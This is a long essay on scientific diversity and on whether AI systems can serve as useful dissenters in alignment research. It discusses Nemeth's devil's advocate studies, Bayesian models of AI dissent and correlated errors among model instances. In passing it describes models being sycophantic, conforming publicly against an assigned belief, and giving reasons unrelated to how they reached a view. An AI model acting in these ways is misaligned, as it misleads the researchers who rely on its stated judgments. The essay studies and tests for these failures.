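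She can hold one of these attitudes without the others because different things should change each one. Evidence about future agents should change what she believes. She should drop her working assumption once the gaps become the weak point of the design, even if she has learned nothing new about them. Whether she should pursue the claim depends partly on how many people already work on it, which doesn't affect whether it is true. She has little reason to advocate it to an audience that has already read Thornley.

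The argument for diversity requires that people pursue different approaches, whether or not they believe in them. Kitcher's success functions depend on how many people work on an approach, whatever they think of it. Suppose a researcher gives a neglected claim a 15 percent chance of being true, but expects that a month of her work on it would raise the community's chance of reaching the right answer by 2 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points if she joined everyone else. She should spend the month on the claim and still think it is probably false. In Zollman's simulations, dogmatism is needed to keep a method in use only because every agent uses whichever method it rates higher. An agent who used a method because nobody else did, while knowing that it looked worse, would produce the same data as a dogmatic agent.

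Philosophers have defended this separation in several ways. Larry Laudan proposed in 1977 that scientists should pursue the theory currently solving problems at the highest rate, even if they have more reason to accept another. Will Fleisher, in *Rational Endorsement* (2018), argued that a researcher can be committed to a theory during inquiry without believing it. The researcher's reasons for this commitment can include its effect on how the community divides its work.

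Zach Barnett's *Philosophy without Belief* (2019) starts from a dilemma. If many competent colleagues reject a philosopher's view, it may be irrational for her to believe it, but if she doesn't believe it, she seems insincere when she defends it. Barnett answers that she can set the disagreement aside, reason from the arguments alone, and sincerely hold whatever view she reaches that way. Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright went further in a 2021 paper, arguing that scientists may properly publish conclusions they neither believe nor have justified. In their view, science could not succeed in the long run if it held published results to the standards of ordinary assertion. Their position would permit researchers to advocate a view without believing it, as well as to pursue one, but this works best if readers know the convention.

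### When good reasoning makes a worse group

In Zollman's account of ulcer research, each scientist followed the evidence sensibly, but the field went wrong for thirty years. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) generalized the point in *The Independence Thesis*, arguing that rational individuals can form an irrational group and that irrational individuals can form a rational one. If so, we can't infer how to organize a scientific community from how its members should reason, or the reverse. They define four criteria of rationality and prove that judgments of individual and group rationality can diverge under them.

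Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, urge skepticism about supposed real-world cases of irrational individuals forming rational groups. They argue that one prominent example, the information cascade, is better understood as cooperation in the search for knowledge. This reading is appealing in the marble example, where the fourth person could announce blue, the color she mostly drew. Announcing blue would be a mistake if she were stating what she should believe, but it is a helpful and rational way to tell the others what she drew.

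Du Toit's case looks similar. His persistence was unreasonable only if he was too confident in continental drift. A geologist who thought drift improbable and developed it anyway could have helped the field just as much. Separating pursuit from belief therefore removes much of the conflict between individual and group rationality. Pursuing an unpopular view can still harm a human researcher's career, but AI instances don't face that risk.

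### Agreeing on the odds while working apart

If dissenters don't need to believe their views, a community could in principle agree completely about the evidence and still divide its work. A recent simulation of disagreement between peers, meaning people who are equally well informed and competent, tests this. On the conciliatory view, peers who disagree should each move toward the other's opinion, while on the steadfast view they may keep their own.

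Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt use the dispute over *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, to argue that sustained disagreement helps science by leading people to look for new evidence. In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues reply that looking for evidence is a form of inquiry, not a state of belief. A scientist can lower her confidence after hearing from a colleague and carry on with the same experiments.

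Their model extends Zollman's. After agents have pooled their data in each round, they also tell each other their estimates of both methods. Steadfast agents ignore this information. Some conciliatory agents adopt the group's average estimate. Others keep their estimate $c$ but hold it less firmly, by shrinking the tally of successes $\alpha$ and failures $\beta$ behind it:

$$\alpha'=c\,\Big(\alpha+\beta-w\sum_j|c-c_j|\Big),\qquad \beta'=(1-c)\Big(\alpha+\beta-w\sum_j|c-c_j|\Big).$$

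Here the $c_j$ are the other agents' estimates, and $w$, which Justin and colleagues set at 10,000, measures how seriously agents take disagreement. Suppose an agent has recorded 1,000 successes and 1,000 failures, so her estimate of the method's success rate is 0.5, and her only colleague's estimate is 0.51. The difference of 0.01 takes 100 off her total, leaving 950 successes and 950 failures. Her estimate is still 0.5, but new data will now change it more easily.

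Justin and colleagues combined these responses with three rules for choosing a method, in fully connected groups of 3 to 12 agents. The agents chose between two methods, with success rates of 0.501 and 0.500. When agents always used the method they rated higher, the conciliatory groups found the better method significantly less often than the steadfast ones. Agents who share one estimate all use the same method, so the group has no transient diversity.

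Under the second rule, each agent used the method it rated lower in one round out of 200, chosen at random. Conciliatory and steadfast groups then did equally well. In a group of ten, this exploration adds up to about 500 batches of 1,000 attempts over a full run. Those half a million attempts give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.0007. The true difference between the methods is 0.001, so a group that has settled on the worse one will usually find out, though not always.

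The third rule made agents wait to switch until the other method had looked better for a set number of rounds. With a wait of ten rounds, both kinds of group improved, but the steadfast ones kept a lead. With a wait of fifty rounds, the lead was small, with groups of ten steadfast agents succeeding in 95.7 percent of runs and conciliatory groups in 93.1 percent.

An AI system could therefore give the same probabilities as everyone else and still contribute diversity, if someone assigns a few sessions to the view it considers less likely. Exploring takes fewer resources for a language model than for many scientists. Justin and colleagues mention experimental physics, where the cost of equipment can rule it out. A session on a neglected argument requires very little beyond the time someone spends reading the result.

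### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Arguing for a view in public helps only if it changes how listeners think, and the psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long argued that role-played dissent doesn't do this. She describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In an experiment that she began in 1998, groups of four sat at a table, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. They discussed a personal injury case and had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight ranges between $1 and more than $525,000. Everyone started below $150,000. The messages each participant received from the other three were scripted. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third also agreed in one condition, sincerely favored high compensation in another, and in another argued for it because the experimenter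 had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments for high compensation were identical in both cases.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own, as opposed to paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in favor of the position they already held. The devil's advocate seems to have helped them convince themselves that they were right.

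Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it matters what the devil's advocate believes. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same dissenting comments in every group. Some groups took her for a sincere dissenter. Others knew she was playing devil's advocate, and either didn't know her real opinion, knew she disagreed with what she was arguing, or knew she agreed with it. Afterwards, participants suggested as many solutions as they could. They came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, only after sincere dissent, and the devil's advocate's own opinion made no difference.

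This is surprising because in one condition everybody knew that the devil's advocate believed her arguments. She lost influence just because someone had asked her to make them. Nemeth suggests that listeners respond differently to a person playing a role because they have no hope of changing her position. If so, giving an AI system genuine beliefs wouldn't be enough to make its dissent effective, because a user who types "argue against me" knows that the argument was requested.

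The closest thing to an independent replication is a study by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey of 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups had members who actually preferred different options, and others used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to keep groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they favored. But people who preferred different options presumably also made different arguments, so the study isolates the effect of sincerity less cleanly than Nemeth's scripts do.

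Sincere dissenters can be useful even when they are wrong. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave groups a problem they could solve only by combining what each member knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever solved it. Groups that began with some disagreement solved it significantly more often, even when nobody had started with the right answer. Groups did better still when one dissenter had been right from the start.

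These experiments are short, involve strangers, and measure how people think or whether they solve a puzzle. They are less informative about a research field, where people can spend months on an argument and may forget who first made it or why. A listener who discounts a devil's advocate during an eight-round discussion might still take the same argument seriously in a paper.

### Language models in the role

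*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that human devil's advocates can also struggle to argue points they don't believe, and that their objections become superficial. Nemeth's scripts deliberately excluded this weakness. A language model can probably argue such points better, but trials so far have had mixed results on whether people listen to it.

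Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hiring task with one correct answer. Each member knew different facts about the candidates, so the group had to combine those facts to find the answer. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation and could summarize it, prompt quiet members, or argue for another option when people were agreeing too quickly. It didn't know which candidate was correct. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5 percent of the groups with GPT-5 and 32.6 percent of those without.

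Dissent may have had little to do with this large improvement. The devil's advocate messages came together with the summaries and prompts, so their separate effect is unknown. The AI also more than quadrupled the odds of a unanimous vote. Since only a unanimous vote could count as correct, some of the gain may come from members agreeing more often rather than from better judgment. In a larger experiment with 1,475 people, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) found that a GPT-4o facilitator got groups to share more information but had no significant effect on their final decisions. Human facilitators had no significant effect either.

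Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested dissent more directly. They split 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and gave the junior instructions that led them to prefer a different option from the seniors. The seniors decided whether the junior would get a bonus. In one condition, an AI raised counterarguments in the form of questions after every eight messages. Juniors then rated their overall experience of the discussion at 4.92 out of 7, compared with 3.79 without AI. Across all conditions, though, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80 percent of the time.

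In another condition, the junior could send her objections privately to the AI, which rephrased them and posted them as its own. Juniors' overall rating fell to 2.92, and they felt less safe expressing disagreement. Several said that the group had ignored their points, and one senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The objections were sincere, but the seniors seem to have given them less weight because they thought the AI had raised them. This explanation rests on interviews, and the seniors might have ignored a junior colleague as well.

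People don't always disregard a dissenting AI. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) studied people who received advice from several AI systems at once. Unanimous advice pressured them to conform, but a single dissenting system reduced the pressure and encouraged them to reconsider. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that among people, a majority's power lies in its unanimity, which even a mistaken challenger can break. Breaking unanimity may be easier for an AI than getting people to think harder about the other side.

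If everyone in a junior alignment researcher's group takes the coherence argument for granted, an objection from an AI could make it easier for her to say that she has doubts too. But most of these trials involved practical decisions, and several had answers that the experimenters could check, so they don't show whether an AI devil's advocate improves arguments about future agents.

### What could replace sincerity

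Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. It is easier to ask whether an AI system could give listeners what a sincere dissenter gives them. A sincere dissenter usually holds her view from one day to the next, can give specific reasons for it, and may change her mind if someone answers those reasons. An AI system could do the same, even if no one has settled whether it believes what it says.

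Research on minority influence suggests that consistency makes a minority persuasive only when listeners can see that its answers track something real. Serge Moscovici asked people to name the color of blue slides while a minority in the group called them green. Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* describes a 1974 version in which Nemeth and two colleagues varied the minority's answers. The minority had no influence when its answers followed no obvious pattern. When its answers tracked the slides' brightness, it influenced others' answers in about a fifth of trials, even though it was wrong about the color.

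Something similar may be true of AI agents. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that agents had more influence when they expressed themselves consistently across interactions. People also resisted wording they thought an AI had written, so even a consistent agent has to overcome some initial distrust.

A model instructed to hold a position won't necessarily stick to it. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave most of the AI agents in a discussion a private belief that opposed a policy and instructed them to share their thoughts "while fitting in". They conformed in public 55 to 65 percent of the time. Because the agents were practically told to conform, the experiment provides little evidence of how they would behave without that instruction, but it does show how easily another line in the same prompt can override an assigned belief.

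A researcher could test whether a system has a stable position by opening twenty new sessions and asking in each how likely it is that preferential gaps would survive training. In some sessions she would present herself as a defender of the coherence argument, in others as a critic, and in the rest she would give no opinion. If the answers all fall between 20 and 30 percent, the system has a stable position. If it tells defenders 10 percent and critics 70 percent, it is being sycophantic.

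She could then ask the system for its reasons and check whether it identifies a premise and explains what is wrong with it. Finally, she could present a strong counterargument in some sessions, such as Wentworth and Lorell's contract between subagents, and a bad one that sounds just as confident in others. The system should change its position noticeably after the strong argument and hardly at all after the bad one. She has to know which argument is strong, so she should start with arguments that specialists have already examined.

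The case for treating such a system as a real dissenter is that it would do most of what a community needs from one. It would keep a neglected argument available, and researchers could make progress by arguing with it, which Nemeth says is impossible with a role-player. Requiring more seems unfair, because human dissenters also pick up views from teachers and friends, and the reasons they give are not always the ones that persuaded them.

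There are serious arguments on the other side. A human who dissents usually gives up time and sometimes reputation. Colleagues can infer that she thinks the view is worth the sacrifice, which gives them some evidence about it before they read her arguments. An AI system gives up nothing, so its willingness to argue for a view is much weaker evidence. It can also hold a view consistently across sessions because of a mistake in its training data. Finally, it might give excellent reasons that played no part in how it reached its position, in which case refuting them could change nothing beyond what it says in that session.

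Passing these tests seems enough to make an AI's arguments worth reading and its proposals worth pursuing, but not enough to count the AI as one more informed person who disagrees with the field. Du Toit's belief in drift is itself some evidence about drift, whereas a researcher who learns that an AI system consistently defends preferential gaps should mostly wait to see the arguments.

### Stating three things separately

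An AI collaborator can pursue a minority view honestly if it separately states what most researchers think, how likely it thinks the view is to be true, and why it is working on the view anyway. For example, it might report that most researchers probably expect capable agents to close the gaps in their preferences, and that it sees a 15 percent chance that the gaps survive. It might add that it proposes studying them because few people do and a positive result would change how engineers design shutdown mechanisms. A reader can then object to one of these statements without rejecting the others. She might think the system has misjudged the consensus but chosen a sensible project.

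Barnett's idea suggests a refinement in which the system gives two probabilities, say 40 percent based on the arguments alone and 15 percent after taking expert disagreement into account. If it gave only the lower figure, a reader who then adjusted for the experts' opinion would count that opinion twice. It is doubtful that current systems can separate the two figures reliably, since they learned the arguments and the experts' opinions from the same text.

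Developers' rules can allow this. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behavior the company wants Claude to have. Infinity Compliance's *Anthropic is training Claude to disagree* quotes the constitution's statement that Claude should "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". The constitution also allows Claude to argue for positions it has been assigned. According to thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic treats playing devil's advocate as a "performative assertion", which its honesty rules don't forbid.

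OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it said that models should avoid steering users to serve an agenda and be objective by default. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, also by thezvi, lists rules from an earlier version under which models should present perspectives from any point on the opinion spectrum and should not lie. OpenAI revises the document, so the current wording may differ.

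Both sets of rules would let a model write the best case against the coherence argument if a user asked for it. They seem to differ more when a user asks what the model thinks. Anthropic's passage encourages Claude to give its own assessment, even when it disagrees with the experts, whereas OpenAI's default leans toward an objective account of the competing views. A researcher who wants dissent from an OpenAI model may therefore have to ask for it. However, the models' behavior may differ less than the documents do.

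Neither company's rules fit well with secretly assigned dissent. A laboratory might instruct some sessions to defend neglected views without telling anyone, to keep its researchers from agreeing too soon. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that OpenAI prohibits developers from presenting an AI as neutral while it pushes an agenda. The laboratory would therefore have to disclose the assignment, but in Nemeth's experiments, knowing that dissent was assigned made it ineffective. She also found that telling people the advocate agreed with the position didn't help. An honest laboratory may have to accept that assigned AI dissent will change fewer minds than sincere human dissent, and use it mainly to find and develop arguments that people can judge for themselves.

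## Correlated dissent and contrarianism

Researchers don't have time to check every argument an AI system could give them, and some arguments are too hard to judge even with time. They may still wonder whether a system's disagreement alone should lower their confidence in the consensus, and whether disagreement from ten systems should lower it further. Both answers depend on what made the systems disagree.

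### Two separate faults

LessWrong's *Contrarianism* page defines a contrarian as someone who holds a position against the majority. By that definition, Barry Marshall was a contrarian about ulcers. A stricter definition, more useful for judging evidence, limits contrarianism to dissent produced by opposition to the consensus itself rather than by reasons that bear on the question. People sometimes dissent this way to look clever. According to *Intellectual Hipsters and Meta-Contrarianism*, a 2010 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, pointing out that death has benefits can signal intelligence because the benefits are hard to notice. A user can get similar behavior from an AI system by telling it to challenge whatever most experts think.

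Dissent is correlated when many systems, or many copies of one system, depart from the consensus in the same direction. A lone system can be contrarian without any such correlation. Conversely, a thousand instances might each examine the coherence argument carefully and reject it because they all learned Thornley's objection from the same text. Their dissent would be correlated but not contrarian, because the objection bears on the question.

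Contrarians can reject a consensus in different ways. If AI systems had been told in 1970 to reject the usual explanation of ulcers, some might have blamed bacteria and others diet. But on a yes-or-no question there is only one way to disagree, so all contrarians give the same answer.

If the consensus is wrong and ten people independently see why, they will all dissent in the same direction, so correlation is not always a fault. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines two students who each get five sixths of their logic problems right. They will agree at least two thirds of the time, even if they work independently. Correlation is a problem when the systems tend to make the same mistakes, because they would then often dissent together even if the consensus were right.

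### Sycophancy and sampling noise

Sycophancy and sampling noise can also look like dissent, but they aren't contrarianism because neither involves opposition to the consensus. Different things would make the system change its answer, depending on the cause.

| What produces the dissent | What would tend to reverse it |
|---|---|
| Contrarianism | Being told that most experts hold the opposite view |
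| Sycophancy | A user with the opposite opinion |
| Sampling noise | Asking the same question again |
| Reasons that bear on the question | A good reply to those reasons |

A researcher can test for the first cause by describing an obscure or invented dispute and varying which side most experts take. A sensible system might move a little toward the majority, since expert opinion is some evidence, while a contrarian system would move away from it.

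Barnett's example of a student named Chad fits sampling noise well. Before answering a logic problem, Chad rolls a die. If he rolls a six, he writes the opposite of his classmate Beth's answer, and otherwise he copies her. Chad is usually right if Beth is, but someone who has already seen Beth's answer learns only whether he rolled a six. Likewise, if a model is known to defend the coherence argument in most sessions, a researcher who sees it attack the argument in the next session learns only which way the sampling went, unless the attack contains an objection she hadn't heard.

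### How far dissent should lower confidence

Suppose that the consensus is right on 80 percent of questions of a certain kind, and that each question has two possible answers. Let $C$ mean that the consensus is right, $W$ that it is wrong, and $D$ that an AI system dissents. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the consensus is right after the system has dissented:

$$P(C\mid D)=\frac{0.8\,P(D\mid C)}{0.8\,P(D\mid C)+0.2\,P(D\mid W)}.$$

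Only the likelihood ratio matters, which is the dissent rate $P(D\mid W)$ divided by the dissent rate $P(D\mid C)$. A system that always negates the consensus has a dissent rate of 100 percent in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80 percent. Barnett calls this perverse dependence, because anyone who knows the consensus can predict the system's answer with certainty.

A reasoner who is right 70 percent of the time, and whose errors are independent of the field's, dissents on 30 percent of the questions the consensus gets right and 70 percent of those it gets wrong. Her dissent lowers the probability that the consensus is right to $0.24/(0.24+0.14)$, or about 63 percent. The consensus is still probably right, but it is worth rechecking.

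| Type of system | Dissents when consensus is right | Dissents when consensus is wrong | Confidence in consensus after dissent | Confidence in consensus after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always negates | 100% | 100% | 80% | Never agrees |
| Independent reasoner | 30% | 70% | 63% | 90% |
| Negates half the time, reasons otherwise | 65% | 85% | 75% | 90% |
| Rarely dissents | 2% | 10% | 44% | 81% |

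The third system, a partial contrarian, often dissents automatically, so its dissent is weak evidence. But it agrees only when it has reasoned about the question, which makes its agreement as informative as the independent reasoner's. If a user tells a system to be critical and it still endorses the coherence argument, that endorsement is worth noticing, provided the instruction made the system more critical.

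How informative a system's dissent is depends on both its accuracy and how often it shares the field's mistakes. Suppose another system is also right 70 percent of the time, but learned much of what it knows from the field and tends to repeat its mistakes. It is right on 80 percent of the questions that the consensus gets right and only 30 percent of those it gets wrong, so it dissents on 20 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second. Its dissent lowers confidence in the consensus only to 73 percent. A language model is probably closer to this system than to the independent reasoner.

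### Rare dissent from a system trained on the consensus

The last row of the table is the most interesting for AI. On 1,000 questions, the system in that row would dissent on 16 of the 800 that the consensus gets right and 20 of the 200 that it gets wrong. It would miss 180 of the field's errors, so its agreement would be almost no evidence that the consensus is right. But it would be right in 20 of the 36 cases where it dissented.

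A model trained mostly on defenses of a view will tend to repeat them, so it might reject the view only when it has unusually strong reasons to. If so, its dissent could be more informative than that of a system that disagrees freely.

But rarity alone is not evidence of this. A system that dissents on a random 2 percent of questions dissents just as rarely, and its dissent is worthless. The ratio can be as high as five to one only if the training text contains the considerations against the mistaken consensus, perhaps scattered across other subjects, and the model responds to how strong they are. Neither condition is certain to hold.

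Noise also has to be very low. If sampling noise adds 3 percentage points to both dissent rates, they become 5 and 13 percent, and dissent lowers confidence to 61 percent instead of 44. The same 3 points would hardly change the effect of the independent reasoner's dissent.

A researcher can make dissent much weaker evidence by asking repeatedly until she gets it. Suppose the 2 and 10 percent rates apply independently to each session, and she opens fifty sessions. The chance of at least one dissent is then about 64 percent when the consensus is right and over 99 percent when it is wrong. If she learns only that at least one session produced dissent, her confidence in the consensus should fall to about 72 percent. She would do better to count how many of the fifty sessions produced dissent and compare that number with the system's usual rate.

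### Finding the contrarians who are right

Estimating dissent rates requires questions whose answers are already known. Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, proposed a similar test for people. He suspected that some people generally tend toward contrarian views, so that someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center is more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. Others reject a particular consensus because they have thought carefully about it, and thinking the same way should make them right on other questions too.

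To find the second group, he imagined polling ten thousand intellectuals on a long list of contrarian views. A few views he regarded as certainly correct would serve as anchors, including atheism and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If people who held these views were also unusually likely to believe in cold fusion, he would look into cold fusion more seriously. He preferred to analyze the arguments themselves ("meta should be spice, not meat") and suggested this method only for cases where nobody had done so.

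The obvious weakness is that an anchor might be wrong. One commenter asked how someone who can't follow the mathematics of quantum physics could treat many-worlds as settled when experts dispute it. Yudkowsky replied that only the pollster has to be sure of the anchors, not the respondents, but this doesn't explain how the pollster can be sure. He also admitted that his anchors have more in common with one another than with a subject like dietary science, so answering them correctly may not predict much about a respondent's judgment in other fields.

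Scott Alexander raised another doubt in *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015). Someone who lives in a completely delusional world will be wrong about everything. A few such people could make correctness on different questions correlate across a whole sample, even if it didn't correlate among people who are more correct than average.

Ten thousand instances of one AI model count as a single respondent in such a poll. If the anchors are well known, a model can also learn the approved answers from its training text without having any of the habits that would make it right about other questions. Anchors can still expose a pure contrarian, as long as the majority is correct on some of them.

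### When a second believer adds evidence

Ten instances that reach the same dissenting conclusion may not provide ten independent pieces of evidence. Yudkowsky warns in *Argument Screens Off Authority* against combining evidence without knowing how it is related. If one fact alone would make a claim 90 percent likely and another alone would make it 9 percent likely, we can't calculate from those two figures how likely the claim is given both facts.

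Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, applied this to people who share an opinion, such as a guru and followers who believe whatever he believes. Let $X$ mean that the guru believes a claim $H$, and $Y$ that a follower does too. Learning both facts changes the odds in favor of $H$ by a factor of

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X, H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)}.$$

The follower is certain to copy the guru whether or not $H$ is true, so the second fraction is 1 and his belief adds nothing. Goldman showed that a follower's belief can add nothing even if he doesn't always copy. If he adopts 80 percent of the guru's beliefs, and is just as likely to adopt a false one as a true one, the second fraction is still 1. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector." A follower's belief adds evidence only if he is more likely to accept the guru's view when it is true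 than when it is false. That can happen if he investigates separately, or if he listens to the guru's reasons and considers objections that the guru never thought of.

In 2013 the philosopher Jennifer Lackey challenged the usual view that dependent opinions count for nothing. As Barnett reports her argument, a person can depend on someone else's opinion and still exercise judgment. If Chad checks Beth's answer to the logic problem before copying it, or at least satisfies himself that she is reliable, his agreement supports her answer. If he copies it blindly, his agreement doesn't support it, but Lackey says this is because he is being irrational and so isn't Beth's epistemic peer. We don't need the usual view to explain either case.

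Barnett replies with an example about people who tell the sex of chickens. One of them, Dawn, judges by how a chicken moves its head, while millions of others judge by how it struts. Each method is right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either one. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should consider the two equally likely. The millions are rational, are as accurate as Dawn, and did not copy anyone, but they count as one opinion because anybody could have predicted that they would agree.

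Instances of one model are more like these millions than like the guru's followers. They don't copy one another, and each may reason well by ordinary standards, but their shared weights give them similar methods. Barnett's account therefore seems to suit AI better than one that focuses on who copied whom. It also fits Lackey's best cases, because a checker who might have found a mistake is not fully predictable.

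Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra seems sound whenever the second fraction is 1, so the better question is how often real believers are that undiscriminating.

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes two ways experts can be independent. Each can decide autonomously, or they can have different perspectives. Wright thinks both reduce the risk of agreement on a mistake, since both bring in more varied criticism. Separate sessions with one model give a researcher something like autonomous decisions, because no session sees another's answer, but little difference in perspective.

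### How many opinions ten instances amount to

Statisticians have a standard formula for the effective number of independent opinions in a group of $n$:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two members. It comes from averaging. Suppose $n$ instances each estimate the probability that training would preserve preferential gaps, and their errors all have variance $\sigma^2$. If the errors are independent, the average has variance $\sigma^2/n$. If they are correlated, it has variance $\sigma^2\,(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$, which is what $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent estimates would give.

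With ten instances and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is $10/1.9$, or about 5.3. With a correlation of 0.9, it is $10/9.1$, or about 1.1. The effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, so adding instances soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.1, a million instances are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

The formula assumes that all estimates have the same variance and weight, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the estimates aren't all biased in one direction. The correlation is between errors, so a researcher can't calculate it from how often instances agree unless she knows the right answers. If two models both classify 7 as prime, she can't infer from that whether they make the same mistakes.

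The formula also doesn't carry over directly to yes-or-no votes. Suppose ten instances are each right 70 percent of the time. On one question in ten, a text they all learned from makes them give the same answer, and on the rest they answer independently. The correlation between any two is 0.1, so the formula gives 5.3 independent opinions. If all ten dissented, a researcher who counted them as 5.3 independent votes would lower her confidence in the consensus from 80 percent to about 4 percent. The correct figure is 56 percent, because unanimous dissent is much more likely when the shared text has determined the answer.

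If nine of the ten dissented and one didn't, the researcher would know that the shared text hadn't determined their answers. The case against the consensus would then be much stronger than if all ten had dissented, and her confidence in the consensus should fall below 1 percent.

Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a consensus with some dissent can be better evidence than unanimity among human experts, because we would expect unanimity if most of them had uncritically adopted the majority view. One example is climate science, where about 97 percent of abstracts that take a position say that humans contribute to global warming. The argument applies only where experts could plausibly be wrong, so it doesn't cover whether the Earth is round. It is also less useful for instances of a language model, because a lone dissent may be sampling noise.

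Correlation is more certain to harm vote counting than search. If a researcher who is 80 percent confident in the consensus treats ten copies of one dissenting opinion as independent, each right 70 percent of the time, her confidence falls to less than 0.1 percent. It should fall only to 63 percent, the same as if she had asked once.

When AI instances search for new arguments, correlation between them mostly wastes effort. Suppose each instance has a 5 percent chance of finding a good new argument. If ten instances work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 40 percent. If the ten do exactly the same thing nine times out of ten and work independently otherwise, the chance falls to about 9 percent. This is much lower, but still better than using a single instance, as long as readers can recognize the argument and have time to look for it. Correlation sometimes does even less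 harm, as when a block of copies all takes up the only neglected approach.

Similarly, a contrarian system's dissent provides no evidence against the consensus, but instructing the system to avoid the consensus can still lead it to try approaches that nobody else is trying. It may choose poor ones, though, since being unpopular doesn't make an approach promising.

### Building teams of different AI systems

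In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that developers should put less effort into building a single best model and more into building teams of different ones. They say diverse groups explore more possible solutions, keep considering rival hypotheses for longer, and can let some members aim for accuracy while others take risks. In their account, the Wright brothers could pursue powered flight because their community allowed a few people to try something unconventional while most stayed cautious. They think AI teams would get the same benefits without the personal friction that makes diverse human groups hard to run.

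The case for dissent relies largely on models of human communities, including some whose limits are now well known. It also relies on Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem that, under certain conditions, a diverse group of problem-solvers will outperform a group of the best individuals. One condition is that everyone can recognize a better solution when somebody finds it, which conceptual alignment researchers often can't.

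Singer and Garzino Demo identify three ways to make AI agents differ. The simplest is sampling. Developers can raise a setting called temperature, which makes less likely words more probable, or change how many candidate words the software considers. Either change can produce answers that the model would otherwise seldom give. If a model attacks the coherence argument in 20 percent of sessions, the chance of seeing at least one attack in ten sessions is 89 percent. But if it raises a subtler objection once in a thousand sessions, the chance of seeing it in ten sessions is only 1 percent. Raising the temperature may not help much, because *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites research in which doing so increased incoherence more than novelty. It also cites work in which post-training reduced the variety of a model's answers.

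The second source of difference is assigned perspective. In Singer and Garzino Demo's example, one agent analyzes a social crisis as a neoclassical economist and another as a political theorist. The first will concentrate on incentives and the second on power and history. An alignment researcher might ask a model to answer a question as a decision theorist and then as someone who studies how training shapes behavior. This can bring out knowledge missing from the model's default answer, but it can't supply anything the model never learned.

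The third source is what Singer and Garzino Demo call constitution, meaning a model's training data and architecture. A model trained mainly on legal texts will connect concepts differently from one trained on biology, and systems that aren't transformers (the design behind most current language models) may fail in different ways. They expect errors to be much less correlated between models that differ in these ways. That is plausible for the contrasts they describe, but the models researchers use learned from heavily overlapping text, so how much their errors differ has to be measured.

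They also suggest training or instructing some models to be contrarian. That makes sense as a way to broaden a search, if the group can filter out the bad ideas. But a team that voted would have to keep track of which members were contrarians and discount their votes.

### Can a model find its own mistakes?

Singer and Garzino Demo doubt that a single model can replace a diverse team by playing devil's advocate or criticizing its own reasoning. They argue that the critic works from the same probability distribution that produced the error, so it offers only "the most likely critique that a model of its type would generate." If the training data omit some chemical interaction, both the original answer and the critique will miss it. They give no experimental evidence for this claim, and it seems only partly right.

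A model's output distribution depends on the prompt. A model asked what capable agents will be like is completing a different text from one asked to find the weakest step in a given argument. Checking can also be much easier than producing. Factoring 8,051 takes some work, but confirming that it equals 83 times 97 takes one multiplication. A model may defend the coherence argument because most of its training text does. If a user then asks which theorem supports the first premise and what that theorem assumes, the model may correctly list the Completeness axiom and notice that the argument includes no defense of it. The model had this information when it wrote the defense, but did not need it to answer the first question.

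Goldman's second way of becoming partly independent is to consider objections that the first person missed, and this doesn't require a different person. Its value depends on how many errors the check catches. Suppose a first answer is right five sixths of the time, and a checker catches half of the wrong answers and never rejects a right one. An answer that survives the check is right about 91 percent of the time, up from 83. If half of the errors come from blind spots that the checker shares, and it catches half of the rest, the figure is 87 percent. Self-criticism would still help, but only about half as much.

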